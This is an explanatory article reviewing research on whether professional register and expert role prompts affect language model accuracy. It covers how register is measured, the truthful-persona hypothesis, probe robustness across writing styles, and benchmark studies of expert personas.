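# Does a professional register make language model answers more or less accurate?

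## What is a professional register, and how can its effect on accuracy be measured?

A professional register is the vocabulary, sentence structure and conventions typical of a profession's writing, as in a clinical note, a legal memo or a journal article. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text a word or part of a word at a time. The same model can answer a question about a rash in the style of a friend's text message or a dermatologist's letter. Many users ask for a professional register. Some use an expert role prompt, which gives the model a professional identity ("You are an emergency physician"). Others use a tone instruction, which covers only the manner of writing ("use a professional tone").

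A professional register is some evidence of a person's expertise, since most people who write like doctors went to medical school. It is less clear what the register indicates about a language model's answers. Asking for it might cause the model to answer more questions correctly. It might only correlate with accuracy, for example because well-documented subjects produce both. Or it might be unrelated to accuracy and only make answers seem correct.

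### What a register is

The linguists Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as "a variety associated with a particular situation of use". To analyze one, a researcher describes the situation (who addresses whom, in speech or writing, for what purpose), counts the linguistic features common in it, and explains why the situation produces them. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because people are talking directly to each other, while a news report has few of these because its author isn't addressing a particular reader. A dialect is associated with a group of speakers instead of a situation.

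Registers differ in how often they use particular linguistic features, and almost no register has a feature found nowhere else. News reports and conversations both contain nouns and pronouns, for example, but at different rates. A single "pursuant to" therefore doesn't make a text legal writing, and measuring register requires measuring rates. Registers can also be defined broadly or narrowly. Academic prose is a register that includes medical research articles, and the methods sections of experimental medical articles are a narrower register still. "Professional" is therefore a coarse label, and two researchers who use it may have quite different prose in mind.

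Biber and Conrad treat the situation as more basic than the words used in it. They point out that people don't decide to use pronouns and questions and then look for someone to talk to. A language model told to sound like a doctor works in something close to that order. It produces the features of a doctor's language without having a patient, having done an examination or holding a licence.

### The marks of medical, legal and academic prose

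Specialist terms are the most visible mark of medical prose. *Judicial Advice to Medical Practitioners*, a note from 1844, records that a medical witness at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, used the word "tumefaction". The judge asked whether he meant "swelling", a word that would have conveyed the same fact about the patient. He did, and the judge told him to use plain English.

*Developing a contracts law keyword list (CLKL) for academic legal education* lists archaic and rare words, Latinised expressions and noun-heavy constructions among the difficulties of legal English. Legal prose also characteristically uses centre-embedding, which places a definition or condition in the middle of another clause ("The tenant, meaning any person who signs this agreement, shall pay the rent"). According to MIT News' *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style*, cognitive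 scientists asked about 200 people with no legal training to write laws against crimes such as burglary and drunk driving, and then to write stories about the same crimes. The participants used centre-embedding in the laws but wrote the stories plainly. At least this part of the legal register therefore requires no knowledge of law.

Academic prose uses many nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "decision" from "decide"), passives ("the sample was heated"), citations and hedges (words or phrases that mark uncertainty, such as "may" or "it appears that"). A writer may hedge out of real doubt or because the register expects it, and counting hedges doesn't show which reason applies.

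### Detecting a register in model output

The most transparent way to measure register is to count linguistic features. Biber's scheme has 67, from passives and first-person pronouns to "downtoners" such as "barely" and "slightly". *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it with software that tags each word's part of speech and computes rates per 1,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks). An answer of 200 tokens with eight nominalisations has a rate of 40. Because the features tend to rise and fall together, Biber grouped them into six dimensions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) places model output on these dimensions. The first dimension runs from "involved" text, like conversation, to "informational" text, like an encyclopaedia.

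Counting features works well when they are clear-cut. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) built detectors for dialect features that agreed with a panel of experts on 28 of 30 model replies, a kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the same detectors produced too many false positives on users' own messages, so a detector that is accurate on one kind of text may not be accurate on another.

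Jargon scores are narrower measures of register. *MedReadMe* (2024) adds 4.85 for every jargon term in a medical sentence to its Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of schooling needed to read a text. A sentence at grade 9 with two jargon terms therefore scores 18.7. People can identify these terms fairly consistently. In *README* (2023), a project on explaining medical records to patients, annotators reached a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of 0.78.

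Formality classifiers, models that sort sentences into formal and informal, need more caution. In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) report that a conventional classifier accepted 91.1% of roughly 100,000 sentences that a standard dataset labels formal. The researchers then had GPT-4o recheck a sample of 1,000 against a stricter definition, which looks for hedging, nominalisation and passives, and only 98 passed. The dataset's annotators had removed slang and errors from informal sentences, which left tidy casual English, and the classifier had learned to recognise that. The stricter test is much closer to what a study of professional register needs to measure, and a claim that some answers "were formal" means little unless we know which test was used.

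Human ratings are the usual standard, but raters disagree too. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) found that raters agreed less about style than about content or fluency. Automatic metrics correlated strongly with their judgements when ranking eight whole systems (0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect) but weakly for single sentences (0.33 to 0.42, on a different correlation measure). *A Universal Vibe* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) used a language model as a rater, comparing GPT-4o-mini's formality scores with human scores on 30 texts in each of four languages. The overall correlation was 0.62. It was 0.77 in English, not far below the 0.81 between two humans, and 0.37 in Russian.

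An automatic score is good enough to show that a thousand answers written under one instruction are more formal on average than a thousand written under another, but it is unreliable for judging whether any one answer is professional. A study that correlates each answer's style with its correctness depends on these individual scores, and noise in them will usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

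### The formal default

Models already write formally when given no instruction, so comparing "professional" with "no instruction" does not compare formal with neutral writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare pairs of countries while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no context. They measured formality by counting Latinate words, long words, nominalisations, passives, citing phrases and contractions, with fewer contractions indicating more formality. The context-free text was about as formal as the news articles and school essays on all six measures, while the Reddit posts and video scripts had five to ten times as many contractions. Hedges were most frequent in the context-free text. This was an exploratory analysis of models reasoning about which country wins, so on its own it is weak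 evidence about ordinary question answering.

Models also tend to write formally in other kinds of text. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models* (2026), all the models wrote less involved text than people do, as measured on Biber's first dimension, when the task was spoken conversation. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that ChatGPT uses nominalisations heavily, writes in a style close to Wikipedia's, and varies its writing less between registers than people do. For *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected over 600 workplace emails from people and models. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied more widely, and when models rewrote the human emails, they made them more formal and empathetic too. One model failed to rewrite emails in a curt, casual style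 until the researchers showed it human examples.

The source of the default is less settled. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) traces it to the formal written text on which all models train, because eleven independently developed models all use words of obligation such as "should" less than people do when giving advice. Kou and colleagues found that later training contributes a lot. They measured how far a model's replies shift when a user's wording shifts, on a scale where 1 means the replies change as much as the requests do. For informal wording, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.41 before this later training and 0.009 after the stage that teaches it which of two replies people prefer. For formal wording, it still scored 0.14 after that stage. The two accounts concern different features and could both be true, but the second shows that raw training text cannot fully explain the default.

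An instruction to write professionally may only slightly change the register of a model that already writes formally. If accuracy does not change, the register may have no effect on it, or the register may have barely changed. Researchers cannot tell which without measuring the style of the outputs.

### One question, four answers

Take the question "What causes scurvy?" The correct answer is a lack of vitamin C.

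| | Plain | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Right | You get scurvy when you don't eat enough vitamin C. | Scurvy is attributable to a deficiency of ascorbic acid (vitamin C). |
| Wrong | You get scurvy when you don't eat enough vitamin D. | Scurvy is attributable to a deficiency of cholecalciferol (vitamin D). |

Within each row of the table, the professional answer drops "you" and the contraction and adds a nominalisation and a chemical name. Within each column, only the vitamin changes. Neither a count of stylistic features nor the wording itself would tell a reader which of the two professional answers is true. The table proves only that style and truth can vary independently. They could still be related in real model output, where a model might produce one of the four combinations far more often than chance would suggest.

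The example is also a register-matched comparison, a test in which the facts and the task stay the same and only the register changes. Adding a claim to one answer easily spoils the comparison. A model asked for a professional answer, for instance, would probably add that the deficiency impairs collagen synthesis. That is true, but the two answers would then differ in content as well as register.

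### Four ways to run the test

Researchers can test the effect of a role by putting the same questions to a model with and without an instruction such as "You are an emergency physician" and comparing the scores. Because they control the instruction, a difference beyond chance comes from it. But a role changes more than wording. It may alter which possibilities the answer covers, what assumptions it reflects about the person asking, and how readily it recommends seeing a doctor. A difference in scores therefore doesn't show that the register affected accuracy.

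Prescribing a tone isolates register better than assigning a professional role does, because the instruction names no identity and asks for no expertise. It can still change the content, since a formal answer may drop a detail or gain a caveat, so evaluators have to check the content as well as the style.

The third option leaves the instructions alone and rewords the question, for example by replacing "swelling" with "tumefaction", so that each question serves as its own control. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both wordings. It gets 150 right both times and 26 wrong both times. Of the other 24, it gets 18 right only in plain wording and 6 right only in professional wording. McNemar's test uses only these 24 and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least that unevenly, which is about 2% of the time. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*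 (2026) uses this test to compare standard-English questions with versions in African American English and Indian English. Those are dialects in Biber and Conrad's terms, but the same design works for professional wording. It measures how a model handles its input, not whether professional-sounding output is more reliable. The two versions must also ask the same thing, and rewording can change the meaning. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which model rewriting shifted the author's meaning even when the prompt allowed only grammar corrections.

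Finally, researchers can take existing answers, score each for style and correctness, and look for a correlation. Of the four methods, only this one describes answers as people ordinarily encounter them. It can reveal a useful warning sign, but it cannot show that register affects accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% of 100 easy questions right and 50% of 100 hard ones, whatever the register, and writes professionally on 80 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones. Its professional answers will be right 82% of the time and its plain ones 58%, a 24-point gap due entirely to the difficulty of the questions.

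Several study designs share confounds, which are differences other than register that could be mistaken for its effect. The most common is length. In the sentence sets that Yu and colleagues built, formal versions averaged 13.8 words and casual ones 10.4. A longer answer has more room for the facts a grader is looking for but also for mistakes, so it can score better on a checklist and worse on a count of false statements. Adding or losing content can affect scores in the same way even when the length doesn't change.

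The grader can also distort the measurement. *BiasScope* (2026) uses the term "formality bias" for the tendency of LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers, to prefer formal wording when nothing calls for it. A judge with this bias will record a gain in accuracy when only the wording has changed. Multiple-choice questions with a fixed key avoid the problem, but they leave the model almost no room to write in any register.

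### Reading the results

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so it depends on whether declined questions count as answers. If a model gets 84 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 6, its accuracy is 84% of all questions and 89% of those it attempted. A cautious professional role could lower the first figure and raise the second.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. The confidence may be stated in the answer ("I am 90% sure") or computed from the probabilities the model assigns to its output. If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence each, it is well calibrated if nine are right and overconfident by 30 points if six are right. A model can be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it is right 84% of the time but always reports 60% confidence.

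AUROC measures how well a signal separates one kind of case from another. For example, suppose two right answers have jargon scores of 8 and 5, and two wrong answers have scores of 6 and 3. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer (8 against 6, 8 against 3, 5 against 3), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 would mean that wrong answers tend to have more jargon.

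Many experiments on register find no significant difference in accuracy, which alone does not show that register has no effect. To test for equivalence, the researcher fixes a margin in advance, say 3 percentage points, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies within that margin. Suppose that of 200 questions, the model answers 13 correctly only in the professional condition and 11 only in the plain one, a difference of 1 point. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 3 points worse to 5 points better, which extends beyond the margin. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, it runs from 0.3 points worse to 2.3 points better. Neither experiment finds a significant difference, but only the larger one provides evidence that any effect is too small to matter.

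## Why might sounding like an expert change what a model gets right?

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in web pages, books and articles. Those texts contradict each other. For example, public health agencies say that COVID vaccines are safe, while conspiracy sites say that the shots can trigger cancer. A model that predicts both kinds of page well must have learned which claims each kind tends to contain, and a page's style is one clue to which kind it is. If professional prose is true more often than casual prose, a professional context might lead the model to continue as a reliable source would. An expert role prompt or a tone instruction could then change which claims the model makes as well as how it words them.

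### The truthful-persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues turned this idea into a testable hypothesis in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). They call each source of training text an "agent", with its own beliefs and style, and a cluster of similar agents a "persona". No single source is right about everything, so to learn a general notion of truth, a model would have to link sources that are reliable on different subjects. Features those sources share, such as formality, could provide the link. According to the hypothesis, a model infers from its context whether a truthful persona is likely to be writing, and answers accordingly. It can do this only if truthful sources write alike in some respect.

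Joshi and colleagues first tested Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65% using the question alone, before Alpaca had produced any of its answer. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds.) Probes that read only the instruction in front of every question did no better than guessing. The question therefore contained some information about whether the answer would be truthful, and the researchers suggest that this came from the question's style or a false assumption in it.

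They then fine-tuned Alpaca, training it further on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, and tested it on the other 164, which concern unrelated facts. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for instance, gives a model no information about climate. The share of truthful answers still rose from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers cut it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

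Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA might come from the model learning to deny things, since many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training cut it to 31%. The evidence that a model can become more truthful in general is therefore weaker than the TruthfulQA result suggests.

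The researchers tested whether truthful sources need something in common by training a small model from scratch on equations by invented agents. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, "3 op 2" might equal 5 for a truthful agent and 1 for an untruthful one. When some agents were truthful about nearly everything, the model gave truthful answers for a truthful agent even on an operator it had never seen that agent use. When each agent was truthful about only some operators, with little overlap between agents, the model had no shared pattern to extend and gave false answers even for the most truthful agent.

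Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the activations just before the model answered, whichever agent the equation named. The model seems to have computed both and then picked one. If larger models work the same way, a professional context can help with a question only when the model has learned the right answer and would otherwise give a wrong one.

None of these experiments varied register. The arithmetic agents had explicit labels instead of writing styles, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge they don't know which features mark a truthful persona, or whether those features are superficial. They also limit the hypothesis to falsehoods in the training text, so it doesn't cover citations or drug doses that the model makes up.

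Other experiments support the more basic claim that models can learn which sources to follow. In *Taken out of context* (2023), models fine-tuned on conflicting descriptions from two invented news outlets learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports that models learn new statements more thoroughly when the statements appear to come from a source that was reliable in earlier training.

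Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, came closer to testing style. They wrote false statements, such as "water itself is highly toxic", as tweets, blog posts, news reports and research papers, and put one before each question. Accuracy fell with every step from tweet to research paper in all three models they tested. A mock research paper presumably has more room for invented evidence than a tweet, so style may not explain the whole effect. But the result suggests that these early models relied more on text in a professional register, and that this made them less accurate when the text was wrong.

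### Training with source labels

A more direct way to use reliability is to label the source of each text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's name in front of every document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the labels out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without labels. Training without labels took 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third.

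After training, Gao and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an expert role prompt. They put a website's name in front of each question without changing the question. One name was 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content, and another was Fact Monster, a trivia site. The scores are percentages of correct answers on four tests of everyday knowledge and school science.

| Label before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
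|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
| 4chan | 53.6 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 41.1 |
| Fact Monster | 60.9 | 52.4 | 70.7 | 45.7 |

Here, changing only the context raised a model's accuracy by up to 7.3 points between the two sites. This is probably the best experimental evidence that the proposed mechanism can work, but it says little about expert role prompts. A trivia site's name suggests both a quiz and a reliable source, and either could help. When the researchers gave each benchmark a fitting label, the label-trained model gained 0.5 points on average and the standard model only 0.1, so most of the benefit required labels during training. On MMLU, which consists of exam questions on academic and professional subjects, the label-trained model scored 36.3% with or without a label.

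It is also unclear whether the model learned anything about reliability. Replacing the website names with random strings during training gave the same 56.7% average, which suggests that the benefit came from marking which documents belong together. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label and found that only web addresses improved pretraining. Quality scores, which might seem the most direct sign of a good source, gave no measurable benefit.

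Unlike a label, a register also requires the model to infer the source from the writing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels on artificial grammars were worse at inferring the hidden source of a short prompt. A model that uses explicit labels well may therefore make poor use of a sentence or two of professional style.

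### Copying a style without gaining knowledge

One reason to doubt that sounding like an expert makes a model more accurate is that models can pick up the tone so easily. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4, acting as the judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of LLaMA's outputs before the training and in 98% to 99% afterwards, about the same as for ChatGPT. Meanwhile, scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, fell from 17 to 10 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20 to 15 for the 13-billion-parameter one. One fine-tuned model answered a question about machine learning with an overview, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its content was completely wrong.

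Gudibande and colleagues attribute these falls to a mismatch between the conversational training data and the benchmarks. The training changed much more than tone, so the falls don't show that an authoritative tone harms recall. The experiment does show that a model can learn nearly all of the tone without gaining any of the facts. Training the same models on narrower data, about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, did teach them facts and raised their scores to 22 and 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

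Later work has confirmed the gap between style and knowledge and partly explained it. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in ten tones, one of them formal, and separately on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended. An evaluating model matched the responses to the right tone 96.3% of the time, but the models trained on the articles answered only 11% of questions about the new events correctly. Nearly 4,000 further experiments showed that much of the difference came from the format of the training data. Models learned facts far better from question-and-answer pairs than from articles, and they learned categorical facts more easily than numerical ones. Facts about the world were not inherently harder to learn than facts about a persona. Style is easy to learn partly because a tone takes only a few bits of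 information, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts.

Models can also learn more than style by imitation. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that models trained on a stronger model's worked solutions picked up its habits of trying alternatives and revisiting earlier steps. But *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small models that copied the form of long reasoning without its logic, sometimes repeating themselves without ever producing an answer. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a weaker model learned an expert model's domain knowledge along with a style of planning that it couldn't carry out. A medical register might help if it brought a useful method with it, such as listing rival diagnoses before choosing one. The benefit would come from the method, which a model could also use in plain English.

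These results are all about training. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can only draw on what the model learned in training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examined what happens inside Llama 3.3 70B when it plays historical figures whose beliefs modern science rejects. A model playing Darwin, for instance, should endorse the claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Prompting made the model adopt the assigned identity in every test, but truth probes showed little change in how it represented the claims.

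Even fine-tuning the model on in-character answers moved the era's false beliefs only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the model's average false statement and 1 is its average true one. A more intensive form of character training moved them 0.12. However, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that many detectors like these probes miss falsehoods told in the voice of an anti-factual character. These roles were also meant to make the model wrong, unlike an expert role, which is meant to make it right. If expert roles work the same way, though, they affect which of its available answers the model gives and don't add new ones.

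### Selecting professional text and making text professional

An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a corpus contains 800 professional sentences and 800 casual ones. Experts wrote 700 of the professional sentences and 300 of the casual ones. In both registers, 95% of experts' sentences are true, compared with 55% of other people's.

| | Professional | Casual |
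|---|---|---|
| By experts | 700, of which 665 true | 300, of which 285 true |
| By others | 100, of which 55 true | 500, of which 275 true |
| Total | 800, of which 720 true (90%) | 800, of which 560 true (70%) |

In this corpus, professional sentences are true 20 percentage points more often than other sentences, but register makes no difference to any writer's accuracy. The whole gap exists because experts tend to write in a professional register more than other writers do. Someone who selects professional sentences from the corpus will get better information because experts wrote most of those sentences.

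Rewriting a text in a professional register may not make it as accurate as text that was already professional. Suppose a model gives 100 casual answers, of which 70 are right, and an editor rewrites them all in professional prose without altering any claim. There are still 70 right answers. In the notation of causal inference, P(true | professional) is 0.9 in the corpus, while P(true | do(professional)) is 0.7 for the edited answers, where "do" means that someone imposed the register. The same holds for any model that settles on an answer before choosing the wording.

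But when the professional context comes before the answer, a model may treat it as evidence about who is writing. In the invented corpus, an expert wrote 37.5% of the casual sentences and 87.5% of the professional ones. A model that had learned what both groups believe, and imitated them in those proportions, would be right 70% of the time in a casual context and 90% in a professional one. This example illustrates the truthful-persona hypothesis. If the hypothesis held, asking for a professional register would cause the improvement.

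A professional context could only help a model on questions whose answers it has learned. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and has learned the right answers to 10 of the 30 it misses. The context could then raise its score to 80 at most. Some researchers have proposed that role prompts interfere with recall. If they do, the role might also make the model miss questions it would otherwise get right, and the net gain would be smaller or negative. Current chatbots probably have less to gain than this example suggests, because developers already train them to give truthful answers in every context, much as Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, and they write formally by default.

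Real text is also less tidy than the invented corpus. *Register Always Matters* (2025) compared models each trained on a single register of web text. How-to instructions and descriptions produced the best benchmark scores, but opinion writing came fourth and news did poorly. These scores depend on the text's subject matter as well as its truth, so they don't show which registers are most truthful. But they do suggest that formality is only a rough guide, even for selecting training text.

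### Do internal signals of truth depend on style?

If a model distinguished truth from falsehood only by style, its internal signals of truth should fail when the style changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tested this on 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers paired each question with its correct answer and with a wrong one, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four registers, which gave 4,000 items. Their instructions included an example of a wrong answer staying wrong, because otherwise Claude corrected errors as it rewrote. So a language model asked to change only the style sometimes changes the content too, unlike the neutral editor in the invented example.

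The researchers then gave each item to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and asked whether the answer was medically correct. They trained a linear probe on each model's activations for 400 of the questions, in the textbook register only, and tested it on the other 100 in all four registers. The table gives the average AUROC for the four models (guessing gives 0.5).

| Register | One question in each register | AUROC | Loss |
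|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" | 0.775 | – |
| Patient | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" | 0.728 | 0.047 |
| Colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 0.631 | 0.144 |

The right and wrong answers in the training set were all in the textbook register, so the probe couldn't separate them by register. It must have used something else that correlated with correctness, and most of this signal carried over to patients' wording and to slang. On clinical notes, which are also a professional register, the probe lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The loss depended on how far the text was from textbook prose, whether or not it was professional. Some of the loss came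 from the probe's narrow training, since a probe trained on all four registers recovered an average of 0.061 on the three that the original probe had never seen.

The average loss across those three registers was 0.095. Moving the same probe to other exam datasets caused larger losses of 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU and 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, where the probe was only slightly better than guessing. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is largely robust to writing style and more fragile when the dataset changes.

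The comparison is less clear-cut than those averages suggest. The loss on clinical notes alone was larger than the loss on MMLU. The researchers also let the probe read from whichever layer of the model (a stage in its processing) worked best on each register's test items, which makes the register results look better. For the other datasets, they fixed the layer in advance. When they fixed it for the registers too, using only textbook questions, the average register loss was 0.160, between the losses on the two datasets.

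Style may be part of the difference between datasets. When 100 MedMCQA questions were rewritten in MedQA's format with the answers unchanged, the probe's score stayed at 0.56. When Claude rewrote the answers as well, the score rose to 0.73. This may be because the new wording resembled the probe's training data or because the rewriting added clues to which answers were wrong, and this comparison can't separate the two.

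Internal signals of truth in these small models therefore depend partly on style, but they don't merely reflect professional style. This is evidence against the idea that a model can recognise a right answer only in expert prose. It doesn't show whether a professional context makes a model more likely to produce a right answer, because the researchers supplied the answers that the probe scored. A loss of 0.10 AUROC also doesn't mean that a model gets 10% fewer questions right in another register.

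## Does telling a model it is an expert raise its scores on tests of knowledge?

Since 2023, researchers have compared models' answers with and without expert role prompts on exam questions, trivia, mathematics problems and open questions. On tests of knowledge, most found that a role changes the average score by at most a few points, in either direction. Some found much larger gains or losses, but these often seem to have causes other than expertise.

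### The first results

Three papers from 2023 encouraged the use of expert roles. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a description of the ideal expert for each request, such as a physicist specialising in atomic structure, and then answer in that role. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the expert answer for 48.5% of 500 requests and the ordinary answer for 23%. But the expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words to the ordinary answers' 108, and the researchers didn't measure how many were correct.

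*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) measured ChatGPT's accuracy when it was given a role. Before each question, the researchers told it that it was, for example, an excellent maths teacher, and inserted a reply in which it accepted the role. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a puzzle about joining the last letters of several words. The researchers think the roles work by triggering step-by-step reasoning. That fits the results on the letter puzzle, where ChatGPT didn't normally reason in steps and where adding only "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy to 53.2%. Professional expertise can't explain all the gains, because telling ChatGPT that it was a coin raised its accuracy on a task about flipping coins from 55% to 89%.

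The third paper, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), tested knowledge by giving the model Vicuna-13B exam questions from MMLU and asking which answer it would choose if it were a certain expert. The model scored higher as an expert in the question's field than as an expert in an unrelated field. However, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas* that the experiment had no control without a role. The difference might have arisen because, for example, a law role made the model worse at chemistry, even if a chemistry role made it no better.

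*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts that gave the model a role with a prompt that gave none. It tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions, using open models from four families. Of the roles, 112 were occupations, and the rest were mostly relationships such as mother or friend. No role raised scores significantly above those from the prompt without a role, and some lowered them. Roles from the question's own field scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than other roles. Prompts that described the listener ("You are talking to a lawyer") scored slightly higher than prompts that described the model ("You are a lawyer").

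Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise significantly if someone could pick the best role for each question. But they calculated this by picking the role after seeing which answers were right. In 162 attempts at a four-option question, a model that guessed every time would almost certainly be right at least once. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, most of their methods barely beat a random choice, and for one model they did worse.

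Two papers from 2024 were also discouraging. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, report that role-play prompts lowered Llama 3's performance on 7 of 12 reasoning datasets. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to replicate the benefits of ExpertPrompting on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, using 750 questions they had checked by hand for errors. Expert roles raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Those two figures give a rough 90% confidence interval from slightly below zero to a little over 2 points, so a large average benefit is unlikely for these models and questions.

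The same replication found no average gain from "Let's think step by step". Newer models often reason in steps without being asked, so a role that worked by prompting such reasoning would have added little.

### Lower exam scores with longer roles

The strongest evidence that expert roles can reduce accuracy comes from Hu, Rostami and Thomason's *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026). They tested six open models, five of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote twelve roles, each in three lengths. Eight were experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and the humanities, and four were defined by their behaviour, such as a critic or a safety monitor. The shortest mathematics role was "You are a mathematician." The longest, at about 150 tokens, described someone who double-checks every calculation and ended with "Accuracy is your highest value."

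On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to describe one model, Qwen2.5-7B, since they are close to its separate results and well above the average for all the models. The paper also gives results for five models with roles chosen to suit each group of subjects:

| Model | No added role (%) | Expert role (%) | Change (points) |
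|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | −2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | −22.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | −2.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | −18.2 |

All five models lost accuracy, but the two largest losses probably don't reflect missing knowledge alone. Llama's score on the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the role seems to have disrupted how the model selected a letter. The role in that case was "helpful assistant", which Hu and colleagues used for both the social sciences and MMLU's "other" subjects because they had no matching expert for either.

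The same substitution complicates the result for Qwen2.5-7B. In the detailed results, the model scored 68.3% in science and technology and 63.6% in the humanities, both with and without a matching expert. Its whole loss came from the two groups of subjects with the helpful-assistant role. Elsewhere, however, the paper reports losses in all four groups, so its figures are not fully consistent on whether a matching expert lowered the model's scores.

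The researchers took as a model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability. The models wrote no explanation, so the roles can't have lowered these scores by changing the style of the answers. The test therefore measures the effect of an expert context rather than of writing in professional prose.

Hu and colleagues tested written answers with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10. The longest role descriptions raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for STEM questions and 0.40 for reasoning, and also helped with writing and roleplay. They lowered scores by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. Hu and colleagues attribute the STEM gain to a more structured format that better suits the scoring model, and say the role added no new facts.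 In one writing example, a model had to draft an email asking for feedback on a financial report. With the writer role, it added a subject line and three numbered points, and its score rose from 7 to 9.

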